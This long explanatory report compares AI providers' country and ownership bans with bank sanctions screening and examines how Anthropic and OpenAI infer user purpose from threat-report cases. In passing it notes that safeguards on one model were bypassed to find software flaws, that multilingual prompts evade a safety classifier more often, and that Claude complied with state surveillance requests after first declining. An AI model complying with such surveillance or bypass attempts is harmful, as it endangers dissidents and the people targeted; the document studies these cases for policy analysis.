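AI providers have adopted the country check and the ownership check. OpenAI began blocking traffic to its developer service from unsupported countries, including China, in July 2024. Anthropic's Supported Regions Policy lists where people may use Claude, and the company's *Commercial Terms* make the policy part of every business customer's contract. In September 2025, Anthropic added an ownership ban that covers any business more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions. A lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* called this the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company.

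Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel Chinese-controlled companies to share data or help intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. It also feared that they would use Claude's output to train competing models. The first reason is about security and the second is partly about competition, but the ban also cost Anthropic revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* puts the loss in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

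Both checks miss people who lie. Anthropic's usage policy forbids reselling access or routing other people's requests through an account, but some businesses do it anyway. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used proxy services to get around its regional ban and held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A company's ownership papers can also be accurate but misleading if a restricted company's managers set up a new firm with no restricted shareholders. Under BIS's red flags, exporters must look into a new customer that shares senior managers with a listed company.

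The bans also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Geely, a Chinese company, owns most of Volvo Cars, so the ownership rule, read literally, bars a Volvo engineer in Gothenburg from using Claude to improve a braking system. The regional rule excludes a journalist in Shanghai who wants help investigating local corruption. Neither rule depends on what the person would use the model for. Export licensing, by contrast, lets an official examine an individual sale and approve it.

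The American order of 12 June 2026 that blocked foreign users from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 took the method further. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it applied even to foreigners inside the United States and to the company's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order came in a letter to one company. Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls*, relaying a Reuters report, says that the government published no rule and that the letter cited the risk of use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

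The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the order kept foreigners from a capability they could get elsewhere.

Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier restricts users based on what they request instead of their nationality, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often, which affects programmers of every nationality.

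## Whose list counts: evidence from sanctions screening

Banks used automated monitors long before AI companies did. They must stop payments involving people and organisations that have been designated, meaning officially put on a sanctions list. A designated person can hardly use a bank at all, even to buy groceries. Screening software therefore doesn't have to judge what a payment is for, only whether the customer is the person on the list. Sanctions screening would be an attractive model for AI monitors if states agreed on who belonged on the list.

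### How a bank screens a payment

A bank first chooses which sanctions lists to screen against. It has to use those of every country whose law binds it. Most international banks also use the American list, kept by the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), because payments in dollars normally pass through American banks.

Software then normalises the names, or puts them into a standard form. It changes capitals to lower case, removes punctuation and expands common abbreviations, so "Ltd" becomes "limited".

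Next, the software scores how similar each name is to the names on the list. One common measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into the other. To allow for length, the software converts the distance into a score out of 100:

score = 100 × (1 − edits ÷ characters in the longer name)

*Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) includes "NPC International" among its test names. The name is on the American list and has 17 characters, including the space. A payment form might shorten it to "N.P.C. Int'l". Without normalisation, turning one into the other takes 12 edits, so the score is only 29. "NVC International", a different name, is one edit away and scores 94. Normalisation makes "N.P.C. Int'l" identical to the listed name, which raises its score to 100, but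 "NVC International" still scores 94.

The bank also sets the score above which a name raises an alert. Allen and Hatfield treat thresholds of 80 to 95 as realistic. At 90, both names raise an alert. At 95, the lookalike raises no alert, but neither does "NPC Internatonal", the listed name with a letter missing, because it also scores 94. No threshold can separate a typing error from a different company when both are one letter away from the listed name.

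People usually review the alerts. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, describes an alert as only a first step, because further information is needed to confirm or discount a sanctions risk. A first-level analyst compares details such as dates of birth and passes doubtful cases to an investigator. The bank then releases the payment or stops it. Under American rules, a bank freezes the money if a listed person has an interest in it. If the transaction is forbidden for another reason, the bank rejects the payment and returns the money to the sender.

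### Why nearly all alerts are false

Suppose a bank screens 1,000,000 payments, of which 10 involve a listed person. Its software detects 95% of true matches and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Payments | Alerts | No alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involve a listed person | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Do not | 999,990 | about 10,000 | about 990,000 |

Of about 10,000 alerts, 9 or 10 will be true. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave about a hundred false alerts for each true one. For half the alerts to be true, the software would have to wrongly flag no more than about one innocent payment in 100,000. The same arithmetic applies to an AI monitor that looks for rare misuse among millions of ordinary conversations.

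"False-positive rate" can mean the share of innocent payments that the software flags (1% here) or the share of alerts that are false (99.9%), so a published figure is hard to interpret without its definition. Banks rarely publish their rates. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026), who works at a Turkish bank, says only that almost all alerts are false.

False alarms are a particular problem for instant payments, which have to arrive within ten seconds. Since January 2025, the EU has therefore required banks in the euro area to check their own customers against its asset-freeze lists at least once a day, and has barred them from repeating that check on each instant payment.

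### Whether language models match names better

Allen and Hatfield of the Federal Reserve tested whether language models could reduce these errors. They took 260 names of organisations and 429 street addresses from the American lists as of March 2025. They paired each one with an exact copy, an unrelated entry, a plausible variant and a misleading lookalike, using GPT-4o to help write the last two. This gave 2,756 pairs. Eight models from four families (Claude, Llama, Mistral and Nova) scored each pair from 0 to 100, as did several conventional "fuzzy matching" methods, including edit distance.

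Compared with the best conventional method, the larger models produced 92% fewer false positives and found about 11% more true matches. The smaller models cut false positives by 80%. The larger models took about three minutes for 400 comparisons that fuzzy matching finished in about seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore tried a cascade in which fuzzy matching settled the obvious cases and a language model checked only the uncertain ones. This cut the larger models' running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy.

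The test was narrower than real screening. It left out people's names and covered ten countries that use the Roman alphabet, whereas many names on the American lists come from Russian, Arabic, Chinese or Farsi. The pairs were also deliberately hard, so the 92% does not predict results on ordinary bank traffic.

Huyut tested the screening of people's names by matching 12,200 invented customers against the British and EU sanctions lists. Conventional matching found every listed person whose name matched exactly, but only 69% of those with Arabic names in Turkish spelling, such as "Abdurrahman" for "Abd al-Rahman". Matching by embeddings, which are numerical representations of text, raised this to 74%, but the rest would not have reached any later reviewer, human or machine.

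Three open models then did the first-level analyst's job of clearing alerts under a written policy. A simple rule that compared dates of birth sent 298 innocent customers to an investigator, while the best model sent 7. Huyut had planned to call a model safe if its miss rate for listed people was at most two percentage points higher than the rule's. A mistake in the test data gave 21 listed people birth dates that conflicted with the list. All three models seemed to pass when these people were included. Without them, the rule missed nobody and the models missed 1.6% to 2.2%, too many to show that they were safe. Huyut recommends using the models only after a fixed date check, with a person handling every doubt about a name.

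*OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) provides a larger public test, using records that human analysts had already compared, drawn from 293 datasets in 45 jurisdictions. Models can also use information that fuzzy matching ignores. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) compares this to the way friends work out which Stephen someone means by mentioning his school or an old girlfriend instead of asking for his tax number.

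All these tests measure whether two records describe the same person or organisation. They don't assess whether a name belongs on the list, so a model is scored as correct for matching a name that a government should never have added. Better matching spares people who merely resemble someone on a list, but it also makes enforcement more reliable against everyone on it, rightly or wrongly.

### Lists that disagree

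All United Nations members must carry out the Security Council's sanctions, but any of the five permanent members can keep a name off the Council's list. States add their own designations, and even close partners choose differently. Huyut's copies of the British and EU lists contained 5,296 different people, of whom roughly 1,800 were on both lists and about two-thirds were on only one. The true overlap is probably larger, because Huyut linked two entries only if they shared a name and a date of birth.

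Some disagreements between sanctions lists are deliberate. The United States designated Hezbollah, the Lebanese party and armed movement, as a single organisation in 1997. In 2013 the EU listed only its military wing, partly because Hezbollah also sat in Lebanon's government. So a payment to one of the party's members of parliament could match the American list but not the European one, even if an American bank and a European bank both identified the recipient correctly.

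The United States and China can each sanction people or companies for carrying out the other's policy. In 2020 the United States designated Carrie Lam, then Hong Kong's chief executive, for implementing Chinese policies that suppressed the city's freedoms. In 2023 China put the American arms maker Lockheed Martin on its "unreliable entity list" for weapons sales to Taiwan that the US government had approved. A monitor that combined the two countries' lists would penalise both Lam and Lockheed.

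States also disagree about which companies a designation covers. OFAC treats a company as blocked if listed persons together own at least half of it. RegAlert's *Publication of International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations Web General License 11* (2026) describes one use of this test, a licence for winding up business with two judges of the International Criminal Court that also covers companies at least half owned by them. The EU considers both ownership and control, such as the power to appoint most of the board. If a listed businessman owns 40% of a shipping firm and picks most of its directors, the EU would normally freeze the firm's assets, while OFAC would not automatically treat the firm as blocked. Ownership is easier for software to check than control, which may depend on a private agreement or a family relationship.

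### Laws against obeying other people's lists

American "primary" sanctions apply to Americans and to transactions with a link to the United States. Under "secondary" sanctions, foreigners can face penalties, such as losing access to American banks, for dealings that take place entirely outside the country. Some governments have responded with blocking statutes, which forbid companies to obey certain foreign laws.

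The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996. The case note *Interpreting an unsatisfactory EU Blocking Statute* explains that it was a response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya that restricted trade by non-Americans. Article 5 forbids people and companies in the EU to comply with the foreign laws listed in the statute's annex, unless the European Commission grants an exemption because refusing to comply would cause serious damage. Anyone harmed by these laws can claim compensation.

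The leading case concerned phone and internet contracts between Telekom Deutschland and the German branch of Bank Melli Iran, an Iranian state-owned bank. The branch had always paid on time. The United States restored secondary sanctions on Iran on 5 November 2018. Eleven days later, Telekom cancelled the bank's contracts with immediate effect, along with those of at least four other companies with links to Iran that were on the American sanctions list. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. After a Hamburg court ordered Telekom to continue the contracts until the notice periods ran out, Telekom gave ordinary notice without stating a reason.

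In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 5 applies even without an order from an American authority, because the threat of penalties can be enough to make companies comply. A company may end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it was following the American sanctions, it has to prove that it wasn't. The court put this burden on the company because a customer can't normally see a supplier's internal files.

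A German court can then declare the cancellation void, unless this would cause the company disproportionate losses. The EU Court of Justice's press release, *Judgment in Case C-124/20 Bank Melli Iran* (2021), says that judges should weigh the statute's aims against Telekom's likely losses, and may consider that Telekom had apparently never asked for an exemption. German law also allows a fine of up to €500,000, which is small compared with half a multinational's revenue.

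The ruling creates a problem for companies that use automated monitors. If a European company's software cut off a customer and recorded "match on OFAC list" as the reason, that record would give the customer's lawyers most of the evidence they needed to challenge the decision.

China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 has a similar purpose. It forbids any organisation or individual from carrying out, or helping to carry out, discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organisations, and lets the victims sue in Chinese courts. Unlike the EU's statute, it also lets the government retaliate by listing people who help make or implement such measures, as well as their close relatives.

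The American list already had a strong effect in Hong Kong. Lam said in November 2020 that the government was paying her salary in cash, which she kept in piles at home because she had no bank account. She was running a Chinese city, and China had not designated her, but banks there, including Chinese ones, depend on access to dollars. In August 2021 Beijing put off a plan to extend the new law to Hong Kong, where it would have forced international banks to choose between the two governments.

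### Refusing more than the law requires

A bank that misses a person on a sanctions list can face an enormous fine. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for breaking American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. A bank that wrongly turns away a customer usually loses only the fees, so over-compliance is predictable.

Aid groups suffer from it because they work where many listed people live. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an American association, about two-thirds of US charities that worked abroad reported trouble with banks, such as delayed transfers and closed accounts. The survey did not establish how much of this was due to sanctions rather than money-laundering rules. Still, governments have had to reassure banks that aid is legal. In December 2022 the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes. After the earthquake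 of February 2023, the United States issued a special licence for relief payments to Syria, although its sanctions already had exceptions for humanitarian work. Banks can still refuse payments that an exemption permits.

### The International Criminal Court

The best recent evidence comes from American sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. The United States is not one of its 125 member states. EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026) sets out the legal dispute. The United States holds that the court has no power over citizens of countries that never accepted it, but the court's founding treaty allows it to try them for crimes committed on a member's territory.

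An executive order of February 2025 allowed the US government to sanction the International Criminal Court's staff and those who help them. *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump* (Duval, 2026) reports that nine of the court's 18 judges were on the sanctions list by September 2026, including its Japanese president, Tomoko Akane. Willkie's *United States sanctions two ICC officials and issues new general license* (2026) gives the official ground for her designation as direct involvement in efforts to investigate or prosecute officials whose governments have not consented to the court's jurisdiction, work that the court's members regard as her job.

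The Asser Institute's *What US sanctions against the ICC mean for international justice* (2026) explains that a designation bars a person from entering the United States, freezes any assets they hold there and forbids anyone under American jurisdiction to provide them with services. An American AI provider would therefore generally have to refuse Akane even a harmless request, such as translating a menu, which a list-based definition would count as misuse along with everything else a designated person does with a model.

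The effects have reached beyond American companies and the United States. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, said in 2025 that Expedia had cancelled his booking for a hotel in France within hours, and that some banks outside the United States had closed sanctioned people's accounts. Expedia is American and may have had no choice. US law did not require the foreign banks to close the accounts if no dollars or Americans were involved, but the banks had reason to fear secondary sanctions.

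In September 2025 the United States also designated three Palestinian human rights groups that had helped the court, including Al-Haq, which appears in OFAC's *International Criminal Court-related Designations; Counter Narcotics and Counter Terrorism Designation Updates* (2025). YouTube then deleted the groups' channels, which held more than 700 videos, and cited sanctions law. Critics replied that American sanctions law exempts informational material, which would mean YouTube went further than the law required. No court had ordered the removal, which was worldwide and so also affected viewers in countries that had not sanctioned Al-Haq.

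#### What the technology companies did

In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had never suspended its services to the court. The two accounts are compatible. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, but it remains unclear who decided to disconnect him.

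In September 2026, before the United States had sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself, Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) reported that Microsoft had stopped working with the court. The claim is unconfirmed, and it comes from the press in Russia, whose president the court wants to arrest. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026), also Russian, reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch cloud company, had given up its contracts with the court. If so, a European company stopped serving a European customer before the sanctions on that customer existed.

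On 9 October 2026 the United States put the International Criminal Court itself on its sanctions list. Quell (2026), in *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*, reported that the sanctions cut the court off from dollars, financial services and technology companies, and give American businesses six months to end their ties with it. *Tutkijat* (2026), in Finland's Demokraatti, likewise says that the sanctions block the court's access to Microsoft's services.

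This describes the general ban but leaves out an exemption. OFAC issued four licences on the same day. Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), a compliance blog post, reproduces their titles, and one licence authorises certain transactions in "Telecommunications and Enterprise Software". Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), relaying a Dutch newspaper, says that this licence lets American companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software and has no end date. Sputnik is Russian state media, but the licence's title supports the main point. Microsoft is therefore probably allowed to keep serving the court for as long as the US government leaves the licence in place.

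Suppliers may stop serving the court even when US licences allow them to continue. In the Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), the sanctions researcher James Patrick Sexton says most companies will already be looking for a way out because Washington can withdraw the licences at any time. A court official estimated that more than 90% of the court's work depended directly or indirectly on American companies at the start of 2025. In its *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026), the Coalition for the International Criminal Court warns that fear of sanctions also threatens the work of groups that give the court evidence or represent victims.

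#### Whether Europe will block the sanctions

The Coalition wants the Commission to add the American measures to the blocking statute at once. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, agrees and wants this done before the temporary licence runs out. Sexton doubts that it would work, because most European companies would rather pay an EU fine than lose access to the American financial system. Duval replies that the court's caterers and electricity suppliers have much less to lose in the United States than banks that traded with Iran. Both are probably right about the companies they have in mind, which suggests that the statute would protect the court's electricity supply more reliably than its bank accounts. Cloud and AI companies resemble the banks, since many are American or depend on American chips and software.

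The Commission can add the measures without a vote in favour from the member states or the European Parliament, but as of 9 November it had not committed to doing so. EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026) reports that Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, called the statute a last resort and that the Commission had set no date. Three of the judges are suing the US government to overturn their designations and the order behind them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

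If the Commission does act, American AI companies could face contradictory duties. The statute binds any company incorporated in the EU, including the Irish subsidiaries through which many American technology companies serve Europe. Suppose a clerk at the court uses a model to summarise witness statements, and no American licence covers the service. American law would forbid the parent company to provide it, while EU law would forbid the subsidiary to refuse because of the American sanctions. The subsidiary could ask the Commission for an exemption, but its monitor would have to allow or block the clerk's request in the meantime.

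## What an AI monitor can infer about purpose

Most rules on AI misuse depend on purpose, so a monitor has to infer it from what the provider can see: the request, the account's history, and facts from outside the service. By contrast, a bank that screens for sanctioned people can ignore what a payment is for.

A user might ask a model for a short email in which the IT department warns staff that their mailboxes are nearly full and asks them to sign in today. Security trainers send emails like this to find out which employees would hand over a password, and thieves send them to get the passwords, so the same text would serve either.

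### Requests, histories and outside facts

If a user asks an AI system to write an email that hurries people to a sign-in page, a good monitor can recognise what the email does from the request alone, however the user words it. It can't tell whether an employer agreed to the email as a training exercise, because that agreement is in a contract the monitor doesn't see. The user's claim that the email is for staff training doesn't settle the question, because a thief could make the same claim.

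Evidence of an attack helps a monitor only if attackers produce it more often than defenders do. Bayes' rule puts this exactly:

odds of an attack after the evidence = odds before × (share of attackers who produce it ÷ share of defenders who produce it)

When both groups write the same words equally often, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Even a more capable classifier couldn't use those words to tell the groups apart.

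Account history can shift the odds considerably. Suppose 40% of thieves' accounts ask for the email on behalf of five unrelated companies in a week, but only 2% of trainers' accounts do. The pattern is then 20 times as common among thieves. If the odds that a user is a thief started at 1 to 99, since innocent users usually far outnumber guilty ones, they become 20 to 99, or about one chance in six. This justifies a closer look but is weak grounds for a ban, because a consultancy that runs drills for many clients would show the same pattern.

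Some purposes can't be seen in any single exchange. Anthropic found a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played invented people. The apps told customers that everyone was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio's standing instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and the deception and the charges for messages were visible only in the wider operation.

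Outside facts include who registered the sign-in page, whether a victim has complained, and whether the employer confirms the contract. They are usually better evidence of purpose than the user's own account, although exporters have learned from end-user checks that documents can be false and site visits are rare.

Even accurate outside facts can mislead. One extortionist in Anthropic's files claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. A background check might have made this person look like a successful security researcher.

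### Anthropic's surveillance cases

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report shows how a provider infers purpose in practice. It describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases are observations from real use, with no control group, and Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new.

In Mali, a single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used the model to build Lakana 360, a phone-surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. According to Anthropic, the platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises a speaker across different SIM cards, and infers secret meetings.

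Phone companies also need software to store call records, so some of the consultant's coding requests could have come from an ordinary telecoms engineer. But ordinary telecoms work would not easily explain why the consultant had Claude remove the warrant requirement from the component that writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number. The check was then off by default, and the platform kept the data indefinitely.

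Anthropic banned the account under its rules against surveillance without consent. It also says the consultant designed the platform to get around Malian law, which requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records. This is the only case discussed here in which Anthropic says a user was circumventing the law of their own country. That claim is based on the company's reading of Malian law, and the customer was part of the Malian state. The ban came too late to stop the platform, which runs on the customer's premises with local AI models.

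The Chinese cases involved police, state security bodies and probable contractors. Many of these users gave their purpose away in their own words:

- A municipal cyber-police unit had Claude produce daily reports on politically sensitive incidents, and a state security bureau used it for briefings on dissidents abroad. The bureau also wrote a manual for its staff, with a prompt that told the model to act as an intelligence analyst for the state.
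- A user linked to a police academy obtained guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control", which could mean close monitoring or a coercive summons.
- Another group compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Its templates had a heading for leverage over each person, and one user disclosed being an information security officer for the Chinese state.
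- An operator tracked Uyghurs in Syria and tried to pay people there to report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. The operator looked for targets with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live.

A fourth operation, probably run by a contractor, summarised 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day and scored them for political sensitivity. A newspaper could ask for much the same summaries, but Anthropic could distinguish this operation from a newspaper because the documents followed government templates and recommended measures that only a state could take. The user had also told Claude to play an analyst serving the Chinese government.

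Anthropic applied its bans on surveillance, profiling and violations of civil liberties, and does not say that any of this work broke Chinese law. Suppressing dissent is official policy in China, so Chinese law probably allowed most of the domestic monitoring, although recruiting informants inside the Syrian army may well have broken Syrian law. A monitor that applied only the user's local law would have had little reason to stop the police briefings.

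A clearly stated purpose didn't guarantee a refusal either. Anthropic reports that Claude at first declined to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest but later produced the guidance naming ten people. In another of the police and state security cases, Claude complied over many sessions.

The investigators relied more on outside facts in the case of S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a commercial vendor that appears to be Israeli and Singaporean. An account acting for S2T, or run by it, gave Claude batches of about 25 social media posts and asked for each writer's location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating. Although market researchers also sort people by age and place, this system separated supporters of a government from its opponents and wrote Arabic briefings in the style of an official report.

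The activity also matched a brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories found in 2023 in leaked Colombian military files. The brochure described fake accounts that infiltrate private chat groups, and the S2T user had created material for more than 255 invented accounts. In June 2026, while the project was still a pilot, Anthropic banned the account for profiling dissidents and for coordinated deception. Anthropic found no evidence that S2T had used the later stages against real people.

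Anthropic doesn't discuss whether any law forbade the S2T project. The vendor seems to have had offices in two countries and customers in the Gulf, and it profiled people in Iran, the Gulf and the diaspora. Several states could have claimed jurisdiction, and some of them may have been the intended buyers.

### Rockets and magnetometers

A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software, which steers and stabilises a flying vehicle. Much of the work resembles ordinary drone engineering, and the cell started from an open-source autopilot. But Anthropic linked the requests to three weapons programmes, including a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. The cell also test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, because within hours the users asked Claude to help explain what had gone wrong.

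Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, and the company banned the accounts under its rule against weapons development. Whether the work was illegal locally depends on which authority's law applies. The Houthi movement controls most of northern Yemen. Anthropic does not name a sponsor, but if the cell worked for the Houthis, the authorities there presumably wanted the rockets, while Yemen's internationally recognised government would consider them illegal. A UN arms embargo has also applied to the movement's leaders since 2015.

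Nearly every request that a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau made to Claude was routine. The manager asked for price quotes, supplier names and tender documents, and said that some German magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, were for civilian biomedical work. Anthropic learned otherwise from briefings the manager wrote with Claude for the bureau's director, which described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls. European law restricted the supply, but Russia had no reason to stop its own defence industry from buying. Anthropic applied its usage policy and its ban on users in Russia.

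### The five biology cases

The surveillance and weapons users had mostly revealed what they were doing by the time Anthropic banned them. The biologists hadn't, and some of them may have had no harmful purpose. Anthropic calls them working scientists and says it does not assert that they intended harm.

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have changed how the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spreads and escapes the immune system. Such research can contribute to vaccines or make a virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic opened an investigation because of the military affiliation and the content of the application.

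In the second case, a researcher at a credible institution exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work could help someone either spot a dangerous natural strain early or create a dangerous strain. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to its weakest ones, and the company judged that the help they gave was mainly clerical.

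The third was a grant application that one user drafted with Claude Opus 5 in about an hour. It proposed work on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. Its stated aim was to weaken a virus by deleting a gene, and the classifiers let the application through. Anthropic points out that knowing which genes defeat the immune system is equally useful to someone who wants to strengthen a virus.

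The remaining two cases concerned venoms and toxins. One researcher catalogued venom molecules and built a system for designing new ones. Painkillers were an explicit goal, but the catalogue also covered molecules that paralyse. Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The vagueness might conceal a weapons project, but scientists also hide details from competitors.

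All five cases involved users from unsupported regions, and Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for breaking its regional policy. It could therefore act without deciding whether anyone was making a medicine or a weapon. If the venom researcher had worked in a supported country, someone would have had to decide that.

Anthropic withholds the countries' names to protect the scientists, so outsiders can't check the local law. Several of the projects had state support, which suggests that the researchers' governments approved of them. That approval doesn't establish a peaceful purpose, since the Biological Weapons Convention exists to restrain governments.

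### Verified access

Anthropic concludes from the toxin cases that in highly technical dual-use work it is "not possible to reliably identify the intent of the user". A classifier strict enough to stop a poisoner would also stop the painkiller researcher, and a looser one would let the model help both. The company thinks it can safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users.

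Anthropic's usage policy names two verification programmes, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program. If a user's application meets the programme's criteria, Anthropic adjusts the real-time safeguards for that user. Everyone else keeps the stricter settings. In biology, Anthropic wants to rely on signals about the account and the institution, keep enough data to notice misuse later, and leave filters in place for the most dangerous content. OpenAI takes a similar approach with its Daybreak Blue setting for vetted defenders.

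Verified access would help the security trainer a good deal, because it gives the provider information that the requests don't contain. The provider could confirm once that the trainer works for a real security firm, and then stop treating every practice email as a possible theft. That check still wouldn't show that each client had agreed to a test.

Verification also works badly when honest people serve a purpose they don't know about. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, and Anthropic notes that most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive work when the programme's goal was to make biological weapons. They had real qualifications, worked at real institutions, and could have answered questions about their intentions sincerely. Checking the institution's other work might have raised doubts, but Biopreparat had a civilian cover to prevent that.

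The opposite error is to refuse legitimate users who lack a recognised employer, such as an independent security tester or a biologist at a small college. They may have good reasons for a request but no document that a distant company will accept. A provider could accept references from other researchers, though that would favour people who already know someone in the programme.

States will also disagree about which institutions are trustworthy, and someone has to decide. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The label reflects an American view of which states are adversaries. A verification programme that relied on such labels would be applying American foreign policy as well as judging purpose, much as American export controls do. There may be good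 security reasons for that, but better evidence about an individual scientist wouldn't change the result.

### OpenAI's investigations

OpenAI has also learned a lot from people who used its model for office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) covers two covert influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the Russian operatives used ChatGPT to update their bosses. These updates exposed campaigns that had not previously been attributed to Russia.

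The Russians ran a supposed research centre on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), its local employees apparently did not know who controlled it and did their research in good faith. If one of them had asked ChatGPT to tidy up an interview with an Indian shopkeeper, both the request and the employee's purpose would have been innocent. A monitor could have discovered the deception only by finding out who ran the centre.

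The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI did not identify the people or organisations responsible. OpenAI cited evidence linking the Russian campaign to a group known as Politology or La Compania, but did not attribute the campaign to a specific actor.

 

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The same user had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations", as the reports called them. These suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model, and that the wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The model refused because of one explicit request, but investigators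 learned much more about the purpose from the status reports.

Some criminals were even less discreet. OpenAI found workers at Cambodian scam centres who asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

Other investigations needed facts from outside the service. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one that began with AI-generated social media posts promoting a self-described expert community in Israel. On their own, the posts would have looked like publicity for an obscure think tank. The investigators then found that the community's website contained copied and misattributed academic work, and that its operators had disguised their Russian origins.

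OpenAI has also judged a case in which it was a target. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes China-linked accounts that campaigned against American data centres and tried to exploit public worries about energy prices. An American with a high electricity bill could ask an AI to write the same posts. One cluster of accounts was also connected to a network that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI may well be right about who was behind this activity, but it profits from data centres, so it isn't a neutral judge of campaigns against them.

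Both companies' reports describe people the companies caught. Users who describe their employer or use the model to report to a boss are easier to catch than those who reveal less, and Anthropic treats openly stated malice as a sign that someone is not very sophisticated. The cases therefore probably make purpose look easier to infer than it is. They also can't show how many innocent accounts looked equally suspicious.

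Attribution is uncertain too, because a provider sees only part of an operation, and only from outside. Anthropic had only medium confidence that a contractor ran the news-summary operation, and low confidence that the operator tracking Uyghurs was a contractor rather than a state security officer. A court would want to hear from the accused before accepting either finding.

### Changing the language or the country

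Unlike threat reports, experiments can test whether a monitor treats a request the same way when only the language or country changes.

Safety classifiers have tended to work best in English. For the 2025 paper *SEALGuard*, Shan and colleagues assembled more than 260,000 safe and unsafe prompts in ten languages, with a focus on Southeast Asia, and tested Llama Guard, Meta's open safety classifier. Compared with its results in English, Llama Guard's success rate across the languages was 9% lower on unsafe prompts and 18% lower on prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. The thief's email would therefore have been somewhat more likely to get through in Thai or Malay.

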